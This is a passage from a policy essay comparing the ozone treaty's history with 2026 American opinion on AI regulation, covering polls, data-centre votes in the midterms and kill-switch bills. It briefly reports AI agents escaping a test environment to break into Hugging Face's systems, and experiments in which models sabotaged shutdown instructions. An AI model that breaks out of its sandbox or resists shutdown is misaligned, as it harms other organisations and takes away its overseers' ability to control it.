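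In the United States, the law kept ozone protection on the agenda. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate substances it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, even without proof. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a legal petition with forcing the agency to plan for protecting the ozone layer long before the science was certain. The lawyer who drafted the petition advised on that account, so it may exaggerate the petition's importance.

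International talks had produced less. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over its Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third compared with earlier decades. The readings were so low that the team first suspected its instruments. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, NASA satellites had recorded the same loss, but quality-control software had flagged the readings as errors. NASA's coloured maps soon showed the public the "hole", a region where the ozone layer has become very thin.

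Nobody had predicted the hole, and scientists disagreed about its cause. Some blamed CFCs, others winds or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was highest. The researchers announced their first results two weeks after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

| Date | What governments agreed | What scientists knew |
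|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US ban on most CFC aerosols | A theory and laboratory chemistry |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: research, no limits | The hole was not yet public |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: CFC use in richer countries to fall by half by 1999 | The hole was known, its cause disputed |
| 1990 | Full phase-out of CFCs in richer countries by 2000 | CFCs were the established cause |
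| 1992 | Phase-out brought forward to 1996 | Ozone was also thinning over populated regions |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 2005 that the treaty guarded against "speculative future dangers" and, unlike earlier environmental agreements, did not respond to harmful events (Benedick (2005)). That is true of the official scientific case, because the negotiators could not rely on an ozone hole that nobody could explain. But the hole probably made them more willing to agree. The same governments had refused limits in March 1985, and they reopened talks in late 1986. *Lessons from Ozone* describes industry resistance as collapsing within two years of the discovery. However, the American legal deadline and DuPont's change of position fall in the same period, so we cannot tell from the timing how much of the change the hole caused.

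The case shows how much governments would do at each stage of the evidence. One rich country adopted a cheap ban on the basis of theory alone. Governments agreed internationally to cut CFCs by half while the ozone hole was still unexplained, and to eliminate them only after scientists had established its cause. Even then, the hole had no known victims. It forms each spring over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, so although the ozone loss was concentrated, the people it might harm were dispersed.

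### Why the rules passed and lasted

Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist who helped explain the ozone hole, has argued that people act on environmental problems that are personal, perceptible and practical to solve. Ozone loss had all three qualities, but some mattered more than others.

The risk of skin cancer made ozone loss a personal threat. In 1987, newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested relying on hats, sunglasses and sun cream instead of a treaty, and the idea met with ridicule. But radon causes lung cancer, which is deadlier, and most people who hear about radon never test for it. Fear of cancer may have helped more with CFCs because people could respond easily, by supporting a rule that applied to somebody else or buying a different deodorant.

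The satellite maps made the loss visible, as a table of readings would not have. Like China's published pollution figures, they depended on instruments and on people trusting those who ran them. They cannot explain the 1978 ban, which came before there was any loss for them to show.

The practical side of regulating CFCs explains more. About 18 companies made most of the world's supply, so governments could control the chemicals at a small number of factories. This is roughly the entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's table, where a few bear the costs and everyone benefits. Olson's argument suggests that a few large firms should also be good at blocking such a rule, and the CFC makers did resist for a decade.

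CFC producers gave way partly because their interests had changed. In September 1986, DuPont endorsed international limits. American law was likely to restrict its CFCs anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements. In March 1988, days after an international panel confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, the company announced that it would stop making them. That decision is equally consistent with self-interest and with its 1974 promise to stop production if CFCs were shown to be harmful.

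Substitutes were affordable, though not all of them existed in 1987. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) describes the international effort to find them. The prospect of a binding limit gave companies a reason to resume research they had dropped, so cheap substitutes were partly a result of the rules. An official American analysis from the late 1980s estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion in the long run and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided. The estimated benefits still exceeded $1 trillion if the United States acted alone. Few precautions have such favorable estimates, and a country that gains by acting alone has little reason to wait for others.

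Other countries had more reason to leave the cost to their neighbours. The treaty weakened that incentive by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which would lose them suppliers or customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a shared fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new.

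The treaty was also designed to be corrected. Members can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the vote binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Between 1987 and 2005, the list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90. The weak first agreement was therefore worth having, even though its 50 percent cut would have let CFCs keep accumulating. Because they could change the schedules later, the ozone negotiators did not have to settle in advance what the danger would look like. European regulators could not settle that question for banks, so they gave up on automatic rules for bank capital.

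Mégie (2006) notes that more than a decade passed between the first warnings and international rules, so even this success was slow. Reisinger's *From Montreal to Kyoto* (2002) examined which elements of Montreal's success might carry over to the climate treaties. Carbon dioxide is as invisible as CFCs, and its harm is as diffuse. But almost every business depends on the fuels that produce it, and in the 1990s cheap substitutes were scarce. This suggests that cost and the number of polluters, more than visibility, explain why the ozone rules were stronger.

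### The disaster that did not happen

Because the ozone treaty worked, some people now doubt that the danger was ever serious. This is known as the preparedness paradox. The economist Alex Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". When Tabarrok wrote a paper on preparing for pandemics, a critic cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an example of a predicted disaster that never came.

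Lieberman (2007), in *Ozone*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, asked whether the Montreal Protocol's twentieth anniversary was worth celebrating and argued that virtually none of the environmentalists' dire predictions had come true. Lieberman (1998), in *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, had drawn lessons from ozone for the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty. Mises Daily's *The Ozone Scare* claims that CFCs are too heavy to reach the stratosphere, but winds mix gases regardless of their weight, and instruments have detected CFCs there since the 1970s.

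The sceptics are right that anybody whose prediction fails can say the precautions worked, so the claim needs an independent test. When precautions are taken and no disaster follows, that alone is weak evidence either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real, and that a rule would avert a real danger four times out of five. If the rule passes and no disaster follows, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 44 percent. Without the rule, the same quiet years would have shown that the danger was not real, provided a real one would certainly have struck by then.

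For ozone, the independent test comes from chemistry. In 2009, NASA researchers led by Paul Newman simulated a world where production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had doubled across the northern mid-latitudes. In 2020, the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for the treaty, also puts the number of cases avoided in the hundreds of millions.

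These figures probably overstate what the treaty itself achieved, because they compare it with a world in which nobody ever acted. Governments would surely have done something once people were getting sunburned within minutes, but CFCs last so long that a late response would still have meant decades of damage. Voters give the treaty little credit because the cases the EPA estimates it will prevent are spread over two centuries of births, and no one can name a person whose cancer it stopped.

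The Year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, so governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Some of the danger was real, and an uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also had few failures. They may have relied less on computers or benefited from repairs that software suppliers made for all their customers. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted. No such comparison is possible for ozone, because all countries share one atmosphere.

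### Recovery that only instruments can follow

Members of the treaty have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that destroy ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The organization co-sponsors an official scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

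The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this progress. In 2025, the hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the growth to unusually strong winds around the South Pole, which trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down. Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the chemicals as it did in 2000, a partial measure of what the treaty prevented in a single season.

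The treaty's weak points are also invisible without measurement. It exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that use instead rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent escaped. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

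Monitoring has exposed cheating too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising when they should have been falling, and traced at least half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public. But WMO now warns that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed building stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. They acknowledged that the gaps mattered but could not agree on how host countries would run the stations, and adopted no decision.

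## AI rules: wide support, low priority

The ozone negotiators dealt with one kind of harm from one group of chemicals, while AI raises many worries at once. People can already see some of the harms but know of others only from tests and forecasts. Most Americans tell pollsters they want rules against both kinds, yet very few name AI when asked what matters most.

### Harms people see and harms they hear about

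Some companies have cut jobs and cited AI, though outsiders can rarely check whether AI was the reason. Parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. Harm from data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, is the easiest to notice, because neighbours can hear them and may blame them for higher electricity bills.

The most severe harms are mostly forecasts. An AI intrusion in July 2026 made cyberattacks less hypothetical, but the large attacks experts warn of have not happened yet. The fear that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen rests on tests of models and expert judgement, not on any outbreak. The evidence that people could lose control of AI comes mainly from experiments. In some of them, models sabotaged instructions to shut down, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

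These forecast harms are even harder to perceive than radon. A test can measure the radon already in a house, but no instrument can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. People have to trust whoever tests the AI models, and that is often the company selling them.

Americans expect harm from AI in many parts of life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what effect adults expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years. The largest shares expected a negative effect on privacy (69 percent), children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). The list did not include cyberattacks, pathogens or loss of control, so the survey cannot show whether people worry less about those.

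Many people expect AI to hurt workers other than themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 70 percent of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. In April 2025, the figures were 56 and 21 percent.

### What people say they want

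On 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about three possible AI rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 55 percent supported this strongly. An independent review before release also had 89 percent support, and 80 percent supported allowing the federal government to block a system found to pose a risk. Verasight published the results in mid-July but ran the poll before that month's intrusion.

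The shares supporting and opposing the safety-test rule add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". Many did so when other questions in the poll allowed it. A third said they did not have enough information to judge the AI industry's own proposals for regulation, and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or the company Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe. People who don't follow the subject can still sensibly want companies to publish safety tests, just as they can want restaurants to pass inspections, but they might not notice if legislators dropped the rule.

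The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 65 percent of 1,330 adults said too little. Between 16 June and 19 July, 68 percent of 1,320 said so, a rise small enough to be due to chance. In each survey, 8 percent said too much.

Opposition to data centres grew much faster. The share who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the same two surveys. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share saying the government had done too little rose by 3.4. People had not become more pessimistic about AI in general, as 42 percent expected it to be bad for the country in the first survey and 39 percent in the second.

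Other polls find wide support for regulation. In Quinnipiac University's March poll of 1,397 adults, 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. In May, 77 percent of 1,002 registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News (2026).

Two polls from the autumn asked about broader fears. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both polls came after the July intrusion, so they do not show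 what people thought before it.

### A danger few people put first

Voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

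These figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities. That is roughly a third of those who prioritized AI, not much more than the 27 percent of all voters who expected extinction. The estimate is rough because of rounding, but most voters who prioritized AI seem to have had something other than extinction in mind.

The claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter allowed only two issues may choose the rent and a relative's medical bills, which are due this month, and still care about a catastrophe at some unknown date. Some may also have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Either way, a politician who ignored the danger would lose few of their votes.

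The figure is even lower in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which asks an open question about the country's biggest problem. The category "advancement of computers/technology" never rose above 1 percent between March and September 2026. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living, 10 percent immigration, and 1 percent pollution or climate change.

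Gallup's poll may miss some concern about AI. Someone worried about losing work to AI might say "jobs", though only 1 percent of respondents named unemployment in September. Gallup also asks about problems facing the country today, so a person who expects disaster in ten years has little reason to mention it.

AI appears far more important to the public when a pollster asks about it directly. In July 2026, 49 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 54 percent for the price of electricity and 44 percent for people being unable to find work.

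Jain argues that AI will stay a low priority until people see it affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The Argument's poll offers some support for this view. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. However, voters may have other reasons to protect factory jobs.

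### Trade-offs and counterarguments

Most of these questions asked people to approve of a rule without giving up anything for it. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. To make the choice harder, most of its policy questions asked respondents to choose between two approaches, each presented with the strongest objection to it.

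Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, but the wording favoured the standards. The question described them as stopping AI from being used to create biological weapons or from evading human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. In a more realistic choice, voters preferred required to voluntary government review of the most capable models by 65 to 22 percent. Across eight questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

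Support for stricter measures depended on the alternative. The institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Yet 82 percent of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, which is close to the ban that most had ranked below safety standards. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so the 82 percent is probably too high.

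Opinion on data centres followed a similar pattern. Fifty-seven percent wanted to ban them locally when the only alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative came with safety standards and help for displaced workers. The institute concluded that voters mainly object to data centres without rules, though some people may simply have welcomed a compromise. Most opponents in Quinnipiac University's March poll cited electricity costs or water use, which safety standards for AI would not change.

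These results are weak evidence of what people would give up for AI rules. Fox News asked voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and 80 percent chose the public while 19 percent chose innovation. For most people, though, slower innovation is a vague loss that falls on somebody else. In the 1970s, support for air pollution laws weakened when pollsters asked people whether they would accept laxer laws in return for more coal.

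The cost of AI safety tests might not deter many people from supporting them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing costs a company $100 million a year and its 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year. If the company passed on the whole cost, each subscriber's annual bill would rise by $2, or less than 1 percent. People may also be less sensitive to price than they seem. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, a much higher price only slightly reduced support for a flood dam.

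Delay could be a greater burden than testing. Medical research is the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas in which most people, 57 percent, expected AI to do good. If a rule postponed a new treatment by a year, patients could see the harm, but the disaster the rule was meant to prevent would remain invisible. Asking people whether they would accept that delay to help prevent a disaster would test their support much better than asking about innovation.

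The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether people still support AI regulation after hearing arguments against it. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, it gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had checked. The proposals covered AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as health care, banking and hiring.

The arguments against regulation, such as the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, convinced between 59 and 69 percent of respondents. The arguments in favour convinced between 77 and 84 percent, so at least a third of respondents must have found both sides convincing. Even so, the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79 percent favoured requiring AI programs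 to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 percent in 2024.

The survey also came close to testing the argument that rules would let China get ahead. Respondents considered a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to attack without human control, and read that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 percent favoured it, down from 81 percent in 2024. The argument about China should be stronger against a purely American rule, which, unlike a treaty, does not promise to bind rivals.

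The Maryland respondents volunteered for online panels, and they read two balanced sets of arguments. A political campaign would be different, because AI companies can afford much more advertising than their critics. Most respondents still wanted regulation after reading the case against it once, alongside the case for it.

### How far the parties differ

Party divided Americans over masks even among people who faced similar risks. On AI, the size of the gap depends on the question.

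| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Require a government test for AI that makes decisions about people (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 81% | 84% | 3 |
| Guarantee an "off switch" for the most powerful systems (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Put protecting the public before innovation (Fox News, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
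| Oppose new data centres in own area (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |

Republicans and Democrats barely differ on questions that describe a rule, and the smallest gaps are within the polls' margins of error. They differ more on how worried they are and how well the government has done. Some Democrats may have said "too little" to criticize President Trump, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to do so. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, also reports that Democrats place more importance than Republicans on most issues, so their greater concern is not limited to AI.

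The 22-point partisan gap on the government's record on AI is as wide as the gap in support for mask wearing in November 2020. Most Republicans still wanted people to wear masks then, and most now think the government has done too little about AI.

AI regulation is still less partisan than other subjects. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of respondents who thought the two would have done about the same, at 24 percent.

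Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, thinks either party could gain by persuading the public that it has the right approach. But if one party made AI safety its cause, the other's supporters might come to oppose it. Voters are already split by party on international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

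Cues from party leaders have had limited effect so far. In July 2025, the Trump administration published a plan that opposed regulating AI on the ground that regulation would keep the country from dominating the field. The Maryland survey began days later and found that Republicans supported regulation as much as Democrats did. Many respondents had probably never heard of the plan, so this was a weak test of party leaders' influence.

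Data centres provided a stronger one. By August 2026, opposition to them had grown so much that Trump came to the industry's defence, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. In November, most Republican voters still did not want a data centre in their area.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was not among the leading issues nationally in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In October, voters in Gallup's survey had put the economy, health care and the war with Iran first.

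Data centres mattered much more to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes them as a top issue for a majority. The two kinds of result are compatible because a voter can call many issues major factors but can choose only one as the most important.

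Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of the 47 local measures that Lundry (2026) tracked across ten states in *Data Center Doldrums*. The side favouring restrictions won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four decisions that had opened farmland to data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent favoured restrictions.

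Lundry concludes that this was an election about the cost of living, and that data centres were "the part of it voters could see". Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* also connects the opposition to electricity bills, but adds wider fears, such as AI taking jobs. Polls cannot easily separate these motives. Quinnipiac University offered opponents of data centres three reasons, electricity costs, water use and noise, so they could not choose the dangers of AI itself.

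Opposing data centres seems to have helped Democrats. Democratic candidates who took a hard line on the centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Climate Power, an advocacy group, said its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in closely fought areas. But voters unhappy with the economy had other reasons to vote against the president's party. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican, so even this visible issue did not outweigh party loyalty for them.

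The voters who restricted data centres were not voting for rules on the AI models inside them. A ban in one town may move the building to another, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. But it protects the residents who voted for it, and they can see what they have kept out. Safety tests on a frontier model would protect people everywhere a little, and no town could identify its own share of the benefit.

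The only restriction to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved, and about 75 percent of the 430 voters rejected it. The ballot did not mention data centres. Nationally, the restricting side averaged 76 percent on measures that mentioned them and 64 percent on the nine that did not, though the measures also differed in other ways. Requiring independent review in advance is closer to the rules proposed for frontier AI than banning a building is, but one vote in a small town is weak evidence.

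## The July 2026 AI intrusion: what a visible incident changed

Data centres are easy to see, but until the summer of 2026, people knew of AI's more severe dangers mainly from tests and forecasts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The intrusion harmed companies rather than people, so it was far milder than the disasters experts warn of. But it was a real event with a known cause, so it offers a first chance to see whether a visible incident leads to rules where warnings had failed to.

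Governments were already acting on AI before July, however, and some of what came after the intrusion would have happened without it.

### What was already under way

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the American government's interest in testing AI models to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The Trump administration then began to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

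President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but pulled back because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to submit their most capable models to federal agencies 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The signed version is voluntary and explicitly says it creates no power to require a licence or approval for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

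The administration also imposed binding restrictions on companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Officials imposed these restrictions because of the models' capabilities, not because of the intrusion.

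On 9 September, more than three months after the order, the rules for the voluntary reviews were still confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president to publish them. Its signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

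The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Date | Under way before 21 July? | Binding on companies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on testing frontier models | 2 June | Yes | No | In effect |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Draft in June | Yes | Would be | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | 23 July | Not publicly | Would be | In committee |
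| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | 28 July | In part | No | A request to the US government |
| EU powers to investigate and fine AI developers | 2 August | Yes | Yes | Requests for information sent |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill (US Senate) | September | Not publicly | Would be | Blocked |
| White House accord | 29 September | No | No | First deadlines on 31 December |

The only binding powers in the table come from a European law passed before the intrusion. Congress had passed none of the bills.

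### Bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to the intrusion. The sponsors had probably started writing it before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to draft a bill.

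The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

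According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The maximum daily fine would normally be $2 million, rising to $20 million for a company that ignored an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the lower maximum fine would exceed that revenue.

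Yet the bill would probably not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. It counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began inside a test. It also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. One reason to exempt tests is that companies provoke dangerous behaviour in them on purpose and would otherwise have to report every result. But a law could exempt tests and still cover an agent that gets out of one.

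Senators made even less progress. In mid-September they had three AI bills and no date for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). John Kennedy proposed a kill switch, Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley a safety bill. Kennedy then tried to pass his bill quickly, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Mark, 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*). One objection was enough because the Senate can skip its usual procedure only if nobody objects.

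That title goes too far, because the House bill was still in committee in late November. But the episode shows that the disagreement did not simply follow party lines. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that views varied widely within both parties.

The FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of frontier AI, also has sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a draft they had published in June. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but the text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu said he would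 reject any bill that stops states from going further than the federal standard. The intrusion gave legislators a reason to act, but it did not settle who should regulate AI.

House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January 2027, elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November. He still wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January.

### The companies' employees ask for help

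On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. By 4 August, it had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), which cited the recent incidents as a reason for mandatory rules.

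The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. The full text, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, never mentions the intrusion. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control.

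On 4 June, before the intrusion, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause, and the organisers would have struggled to collect more than a thousand signatures in a week without earlier preparation. But the intrusion probably made people readier to sign. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the world might have to pace AI development. Zvi, a commentator who had long worried about AI, had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but after the intrusion he wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models' behaviour.

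According to a tally that Zvi quotes, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and are rough. Senior people were more likely to sign. The statement is good evidence of worry among leading researchers and weaker evidence about everyone else.

Companies rarely ask for something that could restrain them. According to the statement, competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 5 if both race and 8 if both slow down, because a slower pace is safer. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its rival gains 10. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would gain more if they both slowed down than if they both raced. A rule that binds both would let them slow down together. DuPont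 had a similar reason to support the ozone treaty.

This answers the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote that the companies "could just stop". It does not fully answer the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. An international agreement would solve that problem only if China joined and others could check that it complied. Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that keep out smaller rivals. That may be part of the motive, but it would not reduce the danger.

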